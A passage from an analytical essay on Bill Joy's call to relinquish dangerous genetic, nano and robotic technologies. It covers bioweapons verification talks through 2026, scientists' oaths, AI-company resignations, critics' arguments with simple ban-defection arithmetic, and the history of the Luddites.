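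The example assumes that inspectors choose sites blindly. A tip from someone inside the programme would let them go straight to the right building. Inspections and whistleblowing in Joy's proposal therefore depend on each other. In 1989 Britain and the United States had an excellent informant but no right to inspect, so Gorbachev could deny everything.

Inspections have limits in chemistry too. Inspectors confirmed that the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023, but secret work is harder to check than declared stocks. Russia belongs to the chemical weapons treaty, yet in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported. Britain linked them to the nerve agent used in a 2018 attack on a former Russian spy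 in England, and to the poison it believes killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny. A poisoning needs so little material that a small laboratory can make enough without resembling a chemical plant. The small groups Joy feared most would be hard to find for the same reason.

### The collapse of 2001

By the summer of 2001, negotiators had met 23 times over six and a half years to draft a protocol, a legally binding addition to the biological treaty. Their chairman had reduced a 343-page draft to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable.

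Mahley argued that visits would almost never uncover anything at a guilty site but could harm innocent ones. Inspectors might learn about American defences against biological attack. They might also learn commercial secrets that are difficult to hide, such as a plant's total capacity, which reveals the size of a company's market, or the layout that makes it efficient. Competitors and hostile governments could make unfounded allegations, which a company could refute only by showing more of what it wanted to protect. Joy's proposed protection for intellectual property would do little to keep such secrets, since a patent does not stop a competitor from working out how much a factory makes.

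Other officials thought imperfect inspections were better than none. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, appeared at the same congressional hearing as Mahley (2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*), two weeks before the rejection. He accepted that the protocol had clear flaws but thought completing it would make the country safer. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, wrote that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports her view and an official's remark that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the text.

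Mahley's point about the number of sites is hard to dispute, but even a 5 percent chance of exposure may deter a government if exposure would do it enough harm. The Soviet government, however, took a risk of this kind for almost two decades, even though tens of thousands of people might have talked.

At a press conference after the speech, Mahley suggested alternatives to the protocol, including "codes of ethics" to remind people that biological weapons "are not things to do". Joy had wanted a code to support inspections, but the American government was now considering one after rejecting inspections.

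### Where the talks stand in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for about two decades. In September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that this seemed to break with more than 20 years of American opposition. Russia called the idea "brilliant". But *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) found that the administration had done nothing further by December. The article also reported that experts disagree about how useful AI would be and that none expects it to solve the problem alone. It added that a growing number think true verification may be impossible because, as Joy also argued, an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons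 programme.

Separate negotiations have been under way since 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group held its second-to-last session in Geneva in August 2026. By the end, according to CBW Events, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, so a single country can block the report, and if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

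The remaining disputes over verification concern what a proposed further working group should discuss and whether any arrangement could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the second point. Success would therefore lead to more talks about verification, with inspections still some way off. Countries have also long disagreed over trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a conflict between countries that want easier access to biological materials and technology and countries that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The current working group will hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and is due to report to a conference in 2027.

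### Bethe, Rotblat and the oath

Joy took the idea of personal refusal from the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1995, 50 years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. Two years later he urged President Clinton not to fund even computer experiments aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapons.

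Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had acted on a similar conviction in late 1944, when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. Joy admired these meetings but thought they had started about 15 years too late. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences extend its work with Pugwash to the new technologies.

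Rotblat, who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, repeated Bethe's appeal in his Nobel lecture and suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. He thought the oath would be most valuable for people starting their careers. He also mentioned a pledge by the American student branch of Pugwash. Signers promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment".

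The word "intended" makes the pledge easy to sign but limits its use against the dangers Joy described. The pledge would forbid someone to build a plague as a weapon, but it would not stop a researcher whose replicator escapes by accident or an engineer whose helpful machine makes people a little more dependent on machines, because neither intends any harm. An oath for GNR would need a list of what scientists should stop doing, which Bethe could provide for his own pledge but Joy did not have.

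### Do codes change what people do?

Many researchers say they would welcome a code. A survey in 2005–06 covered 1,037 nanotechnology researchers at the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network, a group of American university facilities. Of the 847 who answered a question about ethical guidelines for their research, 58.7 percent considered clear guidelines necessary, 34.7 percent considered them desirable but not necessary, and 6.6 percent considered them neither. About 77 percent were at least somewhat willing to spend time learning about the ethics of their field.

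They agreed less about what a code should forbid. For a laboratory's managers to neglect to promote a culture of safety was completely unethical to 50.1 percent of them and somewhat unethical to another 31.5 percent. Opinion was more divided on using nanotechnology to increase human mental abilities. Eighteen percent found such projects not at all acceptable morally and 20.1 percent only slightly acceptable, but most were more favourable. A code forbidding such work would have required many of them to give up something they saw nothing wrong with.

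The survey found support for a code, but that doesn't show that a code works. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill came closer to testing this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing. This instruction made no observable difference to the answers. The test was mild, since the dilemmas were hypothetical and reading a code is a smaller commitment than swearing an oath in public. Still, the result is discouraging, because participants could have followed the code without risking anything.

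The Soviet programme was a much harsher test of conscience. Alibek was a physician, a member of the profession whose oath Joy took as his model. Tens of thousands of others worked in the programme, and almost 18 years passed between its expansion and Pasechnik's defection. Many probably knew too little to report. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. Others may have believed that the Americans were doing the same. An oath does little to overcome secrecy or a sincere belief that the work is defensive.

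Rules have worked better when someone could enforce them. The recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s grew out of biologists' own concerns, but laboratories had to follow them to receive government funding.

### Refusal and whistleblowing at AI companies

Joy's appeal to conscience also covers the people who now build artificial intelligence, several of whom left their jobs in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to the risks. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports,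 October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, recommended such individual decisions more generally. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged staff who care most about safety to quit the leading developers.

This is close to what Bethe asked of weapons scientists, and it has the same weakness as Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944, which did not stop the project from finishing the bomb. Refusal can slow a project only if the people who leave are numerous or hard to replace. It can also hinder whistleblowing, which Joy asked for too. Pasechnik could describe the Soviet programme because he had stayed in it long enough to run an institute. If the most worried employees all leave a company,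 those who remain may be less likely to notice a danger or report it.

Joy expected whistleblowers to suffer greatly for speaking out. Some laws now give them limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not to the press. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Neither law protects employees for refusing lawful work, which is what Bethe wanted scientists to do.

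## Why did critics reject giving up whole fields?

Oaths and inspections bind only the people who accept them, and Joy's best-known critics thought that too many would refuse. Max More and Ray Kurzweil added that even a successful ban on a whole field would do great harm by leaving people sick and poor and delaying work on defences. But most of the responses from 85 readers that *Wired* printed across about ten pages of its July 2000 issue were favourable to Joy, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post by a disappointed critic of his.

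### Would enough people agree?

In an Extropy Institute essay of May 2000, More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He rejected Joy's hope that humanity "could agree, as a species", arguing that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised huge benefits and military power, and that many of them badly needed the benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. More saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought that imposing relinquishment by force would only turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

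Most people could not build an assembler or a plague, so a ban needs the compliance only of those who could and of their governments, not of all six billion people. The nuclear example is also less discouraging than More suggests. Nuclear weapons spread, but fewer than ten states have them.

Eric Drexler had considered the same difficulties in a chapter on strategy in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that individuals who refuse to do dangerous research leave it to others, and that a country that suppresses the research at home lets its rivals take the lead. A worldwide agreement would need verification, and the laboratories could be small enough to hide. Imposing a ban by force would mean overpowering states with nuclear weapons. Drexler preferred that democracies develop the technology together and prepare defences. More develops the point about rivals in his warning about disarmament,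 and Kurzweil, in his warning about underground work, extends the point about hidden laboratories from governments to terrorists.

### A ban that is 99.99 percent effective

The Foresight Institute argued in its draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. Adding nanotechnology to existing weapons treaties might disadvantage only the nations that followed the rules. The participants saw reasonable arguments on both sides and endorsed no treaty.

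The force of this argument depends on how many actors could do the forbidden work. Suppose that there are *N* of them, and that each has a probability *p* of breaking the ban at some point, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Capable actors | Chance of a defection if *p* is 1 percent | Chance of a defection if *p* is 0.01 percent |
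|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If 100 actors could build a technology and each is 99 percent likely to respect a ban, the ban will probably fail. To keep the chance of any defection below 10 percent, each actor's chance of defecting would have to be about one in a thousand. The risk also depends on the number of actors. If each is 99.99 percent likely to comply, a ban will almost certainly hold among ten actors but probably fail among 10,000. The Foresight argument is therefore strong against a ban on something that thousands of small laboratories could make, but weak where scarce equipment limits the number of actors.

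Even well-meaning people could break a ban. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered agents who all want the common good and can each launch an initiative that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because it takes only one agent who overestimates its value. For example, a researcher could build a banned replicator because they sincerely believe it would cure cancer.

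The formula probably overstates the chance of a first defection because it assumes that actors decide independently. Governments watch one another, and each is more likely to comply if the others do. For the same average *p*, this raises the chance that everybody complies. It also means that if one actor defects, others may soon follow.

The guidelines did not apply the 99.99 percent argument to their own rules. They called enforcement "inherently imperfect" but said that unpredictable inspections and swift penalties might still be better than the alternatives. They also suggested that moral repugnance had limited the development and use of biological weapons, even though these are relatively easy to make. More's position was more consistent, because he expected reckless developers to ignore even a narrow ban. A narrow ban does have one advantage in the formula, which is that people give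 up less under it, so each of them has less reason to defect.

### What a leaky ban can still do

The formula gives the chance that somebody will eventually defect, but not when. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, included time in a similar calculation to estimate how long a civilisation lasts when each of *E* independent actors has a probability *P* of destroying it in any year. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*, and the median time to the first disaster is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

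The same arithmetic applies to breaches of a ban. If 100 actors each have a 1 percent chance of breaking the ban in a year, the median wait for the first breach is about eight months. With ten actors, it is about seven years. If those ten are also ten times less likely to break the ban, it is about 69 years, so a ban that is almost certain to fail eventually can still last for decades.

In his letter to *Wired*, reproduced in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people longer to develop defences. A broad ban might also give them longer, but it could stop the research needed to develop those defences.

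By this calculation, a ban helps less when one actor is much more dangerous than the rest. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) used Sotos's formula for 2,755 entities, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The median time to disaster is 251 years. If one of them has a 15 percent chance instead, the median falls to 4.2 years. If a ban then persuades all the others to stop, it rises only to about 4.3 years, because nearly all the danger came from the actor who ignored the ban. This is the best numerical case for More and Kurzweil, who expected such people to carry on despite a ban.

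Sotos also pointed out that defensive technology lowers *E*, because an actor whose weapon no longer works can no longer end civilisation. Supporters of a ban and critics who wanted defences were therefore trying to reduce the same number in different ways. But the actor in the example may depend on the other 2,754 for methods, materials and training. If so, stopping the others would also reduce the 15 percent.

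### Would the work go underground?

Kurzweil thought that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He expected that terrorists and other irresponsible people would then be the only ones with the dangerous expertise. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that banned work can continue in secret on an enormous scale.

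It is harder to believe that secret research would continue unimpeded. A secret laboratory cannot publish, advertise for staff or buy freely from ordinary suppliers, and few outsiders can correct its mistakes. The Soviet state could work under these limits, but a small group might not be able to. If Joy was right that knowledge is the main obstacle, an open field also helps terrorists by giving them journals, trained graduates and commercial tools, much as published American reports apparently helped the Soviet programme.

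The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on timing. Before a field has solved its hardest problems, a ban may deprive terrorists of advances they could not make alone. Once the methods are in textbooks, a ban mainly restrains people who obey the law, and Kurzweil's objection is much stronger. In 2000 genetics was already closer to the textbook stage, while the hardest problems in building an assembler were still unsolved.

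Kurzweil also doubted that anyone could separate nanotechnology from the rest of engineering. He saw it as the inevitable result of a long trend towards smaller parts, which countless projects were following for different reasons. *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* describes it as "not a separate field of study that we can simply relinquish". This is persuasive for nanotechnology in the broad sense, which includes computer chips. But Joy feared self-copying assemblers, and a government could forbid work on those without forbidding small transistors. To show how closely good and bad technology depend on each other, Kurzweil quoted Theodore Kaczynski, who thought that society could not discard the bad parts and keep the good. If Kaczynski were strictly right, Kurzweil's own fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible too.

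### Relinquishment as disarmament

Max More thought that an attempt at worldwide relinquishment would end as partial relinquishment, which he considered worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He hoped that Joy would not become a successful Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. More wanted open societies to speed up instead, and to work on defences against nanotechnology, faster ways to decode and deactivate engineered pathogens, and ways to limit a runaway artificial intelligence.

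Giving up a weapon weakens a country only if the weapon was useful to it. After 1969 the United States had no biological weapons and the Soviet Union built more, but the Americans still had nuclear weapons and defensive research. In The New York Review of Books in 2003, the physicist Freeman Dyson credited Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons largely to the biologist Matthew Meselson, a neighbour of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson argued that the United States would hardly ever want to use the weapons, while terrorists might get hold of some. Dyson's account, in which the United States became safer by disarming alone, supports Joy's explanation of the decision better than Nixon's public statements do.

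More's argument is stronger for a technology that serves attack and defence equally, or that makes a whole economy more productive. A country without molecular nanotechnology might be helpless against one that had it. But every government can consider itself the responsible one, and if they all speed up, the number of capable actors grows. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, Mark Gubrud argued that a race in nanotechnological weapons could shorten warning times, make it harder to tell confrontation from war because of hidden sabotage devices, and cause sudden shifts of power that would alarm the countries left behind. He thought arms control could keep the situation stable, but only with unprecedented cooperation, so his argument makes both racing and restraint seem dangerous.

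In a reply to Joy that *Wired* also printed, the novelist Vernor Vinge suspected that any relinquishment is bad if someone must keep the technology to enforce it. For example, a police force with the only assemblers would have to be trustworthy indefinitely.

More treated the three GNR technologies unevenly. He set genetic engineering aside as an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although Joy considered engineered pathogens the most immediate threat. For AI, he borrowed the business slogan "embrace and extend". He argued that people should absorb advances in computing into their bodies and organisations, so that humans and machines never become opposing sides. This answers Joy's fear of a rival robot species if people can absorb the advances as fast as engineers make them, but it offers no protection from a plague.

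### Disease, ageing and the value of survival

More objected on moral grounds that relinquishment would have victims. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and he expected genetics and nanotechnology to tackle cancer, heart disease, Parkinson's disease, depression and ageing. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and said people accept it because it takes one life at a time. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the technology. He also thought giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

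These objections are strong against a ban on all of biotechnology but weaker against Joy, whose worry about genetics was narrower. They do show that relinquishment causes harm even when it succeeds, and Joy said little about who would suffer it. But the deaths described as "serial extinction" differ from actual extinction, which would end families, cities and research, including research on ageing. When individuals die, other people carry these on.

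More also denied that survival is the highest value. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unrestricted search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He accused Joy of misreading Friedrich Nietzsche, whom Joy had quoted on the dangers of pursuing truth at any price. According to More, Nietzsche liked this danger and had little respect for comfort or caution.

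More's argument against survival at any price is persuasive. Many people would accept some risk to avoid living under permanent censorship. But a mountaineer who prefers adventure to safety mainly risks their own life, while a replicator developed in the same spirit would endanger billions of people who never consented to the risk. Knowledge and progress also need survivors, so even someone who values them above everything else has a strong reason to avoid extinction.

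### Is Joy's argument a form of Pascal's wager?

More compared Joy's reasoning with an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and asked which belief was the better bet. Believers give up little and may gain eternity in Heaven, while unbelievers gain little and may suffer eternal damnation. In More's version of Joy's argument, extinction replaces damnation and relinquishment replaces belief. If relinquishment requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the chance of extinction, the choice is easy. More thought that Joy had set up the bet unfairly, because a global ban had practically no chance of success and would require huge sacrifices.

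The comparison is easier to judge in symbols. Let *L* be the loss from extinction, *C* the cost of relinquishment, and *d* the amount by which relinquishment lowers the probability of extinction. In terms of expected value, relinquishment is worthwhile if

*d* × *L* > *C*

In Pascal's wager *L* is infinite, so any *d* above zero justifies any finite sacrifice. Many people distrust the wager for this reason. The comparison is partly unfair to Joy, whose argument did not need an infinite loss or a tiny probability. He cited John Leslie's estimate of a risk of at least 30 percent, and if that estimate were right and a ban worked, *d* could be large. Max More also conceded that extinction is not as bad as eternity in Hell.

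It is fairer to Joy's claim that even a possibility of extinction called for great caution. But *d* is the amount by which relinquishment would reduce the risk, not the risk itself. If a ban had no effect, *d* would be zero even if the risk were 30 percent. Joy never estimated *d*, and More attacked him on that point.

One traditional reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish believers. Max More's essay contains a similar argument about relinquishment. If partial relinquishment left the technologies to the worst people, it would raise the risk of extinction, and *d*, the reduction in that risk, would be negative. The more someone feared extinction, the more reason they would then have to oppose relinquishment. But More gave no estimate of *d* either, so his charge of loaded dice also applies to his own confidence that a ban would fail.

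### Computer viruses as a test of defence

Kurzweil and More relied on defences, which Joy expected to arrive too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. Kurzweil's main evidence was the success of defensive software against computer viruses, although he gave no source for his estimate of the damage viruses caused.

He thought his case was stronger because computer viruses are not usually deadly. That makes more people willing to write and release them, so fewer people would create a lethal replicator, and those fighting it would be more determined.

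Both points are partly convincing. Most pranksters who write computer viruses would not make a plague. But Joy was worried about people who want to kill, and lethality would not deter them. Intense effort also cannot remove every delay. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected.

Kurzweil's example looks less reassuring after 2026's advances in AI hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The researchers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's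 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was defending the network either, so a real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack.

Defenders have gained from AI too. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. In early November the centre's head, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, but also credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He cited more than a thousand fixes in one month to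 the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

The attacks soon followed. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that by 24 November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with existing tools and cheap, freely available models, but faster and more persistently than before. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models had been 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. A company that restricts its best model may therefore gain only months before others can match it.

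So far, this evidence does not refute Kurzweil. Defenders are still finding and repairing flaws, and most of the damage falls on organisations that neglect basic security. But a repair protects nobody until someone installs it, and biology has the same delay between inventing a vaccine and vaccinating people. Kurzweil's remark that computer viruses are not usually deadly may also stop being true. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

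### Dertouzos on the limits of foresight

Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) that it was arrogant to think human logic could anticipate a technology's effects. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to split the cost of a $2 million processor among many users, and the American defence research agency started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying its contractors more machines. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. Radar, a military invention, became essential to air travel. Joy wanted people to judge technologies in advance, but Dertouzos doubted that they could say even in hindsight whether cars had been good or bad for society.

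Dertouzos's examples concern the uses of a technology, but Joy needed to predict much less. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can create a self-replicating pathogen. If people cannot tell where a field will lead, they also cannot promise that it will cure cancer, which makes More's account of what people would lose through relinquishment less certain.

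Dertouzos proposed waiting for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary, and staying ready to stop when danger was imminent. That works if there is warning of the danger. Joy feared that the final step to uncontrolled replication might be small and sudden, in which case the evidence and the disaster could come at the same time. Dertouzos's own view of AI shows the risk of relying on what experts can see. In 2000 he saw no critical technologies on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent. That assessment has held up less well than the statement, in his answer to Kurzweil, that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would ever come.

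In the same exchange, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill an enemy. He argued that the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant, so progress need not lead to more evil. But the danger can grow even if the ratio stays constant, because the one person in a million who would kill indiscriminately could kill far more people with a plague than with an axe. Dertouzos accepted Kurzweil's remedies, including regulation and ethical guidelines, but thought them incomplete because they relied on reason alone.

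### Dyson's reply

Freeman Dyson accepted more of Joy's case but objected to his remedy. The two debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. The organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position to make the evening interesting. In his later account in The New York Review of Books, he agreed that the dangers were real and predicted that biotechnology would be as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology had been in the twentieth. By then Joy had listed his proposals in *The Washington Post*, including international control of some knowledge and relinquishment of the most dangerous knowledge. Dyson called this censorship of scientific inquiry, and wanted any decision about a ban to count the loss of freedom as a harm.

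Dyson thought that Joy had overlooked how well biologists had governed themselves. After biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium. Biologists around the world stopped the experiments for ten months while two international conferences worked out rules. The rules required stricter containment for riskier experiments and forbade the most dangerous ones. Dyson reported no serious health hazards from the experiments in the following 25 years.

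The research continued and the feared epidemics did not occur, which is good evidence against banning a whole field. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented epidemics, because the experiments may have been safer than people first thought. The moratorium was also a temporary relinquishment. Many scientists stopped promising work before it had hurt anyone, although More's argument would suggest that someone would refuse. But they were a small professional community, and the pause lasted less than a year.

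Dyson's views on the biological weapons treaty also conflict with the 99.99 percent argument. He knew that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty on a vast scale and that nobody could verify compliance, but he still thought the world was far better off with it. Without the treaty, governments would have no legal ground to complain about a weapons programme or to act against it.

Dyson took the principle behind his objection from *Areopagitica*, the poet John Milton's 1644 argument against licensing books before publication. Books had helped to get people killed in religious wars, and a published book was hard to recall. Milton accepted that the state might punish harmful books "thereafter", but not that it should stop them from appearing. He argued that the same material could lead readers to virtue or to sin, so removing it to prevent sin would also remove a source of virtue. Dyson suggested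 reading Milton's argument with the word "experiment" in place of "book".

The parallel works for most experiments, whose harm is limited and whose benefits nobody can foresee. *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) summarises Dyson's position as proceeding and dealing with dangers when they emerge. The parallel fails for the cases that Joy cared about most, because punishment afterwards requires a society that is still able to punish. The biologists whom Dyson praised also departed from Milton's rule by forbidding their most dangerous experiments in advance.

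## Was relinquishment a form of neo-Luddism?

Kurzweil, More and Dyson disputed Joy's reasoning. Other critics thought Joy had simply turned against technology, and people who do so are usually called "Luddites". Whether the word fits Joy depends partly on whether the critic means the textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s or the American activists who revived the name in 1990.

### The Luddites of the 1810s

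The first Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North, active between March 1811 and April 1817. According to Binfield (2004), a historian who edited their writings, they objected when employers used machines and less skilled labour to cut wages and turn out poor goods. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire already worked on machines. They attacked wide frames, which produced cheap material. Employers had this material cut and sewn into stockings, instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked shearing frames, which did the same job but required less skill.

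A declaration of 1 January 1812, reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, shows that the knitters meant to target only certain frames. They threatened frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, and frames whose operators were not paid in coin. They claimed the right to do this under a charter from Charles II, and ended with "God protect the Trade".

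In practice the Luddites were less careful. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a Nottingham magistrate's letter of February 1812, which gives resentment of low-paying employers as the main motive and mentions that frame-breakers had returned some cloth one of them had taken. But the collection also includes a reward notice for the men who broke five frames near Nottingham, all of which were working at full price. In Yorkshire, raiders threatened to blow up a cloth-dresser's premises if they found machinery there again, and Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall. The government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities executed 17 men the following year.

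Binfield argues that machinery was not the main cause of the anger, because the movement faded once food prices fell, some employers made concessions and the government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade. Troops and spies were suppressing the riots at the same time, so the timing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The knitters' list of targets is better evidence that they did not oppose machines in general.

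### The neo-Luddites of the 1990s

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published a "neo-Luddite manifesto". She had been studying people injured by asbestos, pesticides, radiation and drugs. Sale recounts in *The Neo-Luddites* that she thought getting rid of individual dangers such as nuclear weapons was not enough, because the fault lay in a worldview that equated technological development with progress. She denied that technologies are neutral tools. She called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, biogenetic, electromagnetic, television and computer technologies, and for communities to create smaller ones of their own.

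Kirkpatrick Sale, a journalist and a founder of the New York Green Party, became a leader of the movement with his 1995 book *Rebels Against the Future*. He held that industrial technology always does harm and that the harm was growing. In an interview with Culture Change, he described a milder remedy than Glendinning had, in which each community would decide democratically which technologies to keep after weighing their economic, social and environmental harms. But he also endorsed the view that a technology has built-in effects whoever controls it. Jerry Mander, another neo-Luddite, argued that even saints could not run a "good" nuclear power plant, since it would still be dangerous, expensive and centralising.

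The neo-Luddite writers objected to industrial society as a whole, while the knitters had objected to certain frames and employers. Most of these writers relied on books, lawsuits and protest, though Sale also wrote admiringly of environmentalists who disabled logging machinery. They also made compromises in their own use of technology. One editor in the movement, who was inclined to think technology inherently evil, spread that view using e-mail and a laser printer.

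Sale used the name so broadly that it is almost uninformative. He found a Luddite spirit in opposition to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which some polls put at two thirds of the public, and in resistance to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Joy later used as his example of a hopeless defence. Joy qualifies by that standard, but so do a very large number of other people, so Glendinning's programme is a more useful test.

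### Who made the charge?

The first reports were friendly. Markoff introduced Joy as an "unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with an optimistic industry. The best-known attack on Joy as an enemy of technology came a year later, when George Gilder and Richard Vigilante published "Stop everything…IT'S TECHNO-HORROR!" in the March 2001 *American Spectator*. Gilder, a conservative writer on technology, had run the 1998 conference where Joy's conversation with Kurzweil began. According to the article's blurb, which the Foresight Institute quoted in a notice of the exchange, Joy "wants to call the police" on science, technology and the industry that had made him rich, and the Left was overjoyed. The accusation was political. It held that a successful capitalist had given the opponents of free enterprise what they wanted.

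Gilder and Vigilante also doubted that the dangers were feasible, but Kurzweil sided with Joy on this point. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, published their article with a long reply. According to the site's summary, Kurzweil shared their "grave concerns" about Joy's "apparently neo-Luddite calls" to give up broad areas of technology, but criticised their scepticism about the dangers. The summary applied "neo-Luddite" to Joy's proposal, a narrower charge than calling Joy himself a neo-Luddite.

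Virginia Postrel made a similar case without the label in Reason's *Joy, to the World*. She read the essay as "a call for a static world" and an attack on commerce and individual freedom. Her best evidence is a passage near the end, where Joy says that people need outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", a view close to Sale's. But in the same sentence Joy calls growth "largely" a blessing over several hundred years, while Sale thought those centuries had been a disaster for nature and communities. Postrel raised a stronger objection when she asked how anyone could inspect every garage and basement on the planet, which is a problem for Joy's proposal whatever his attitude to technology was.

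### Joy and the Unabomber

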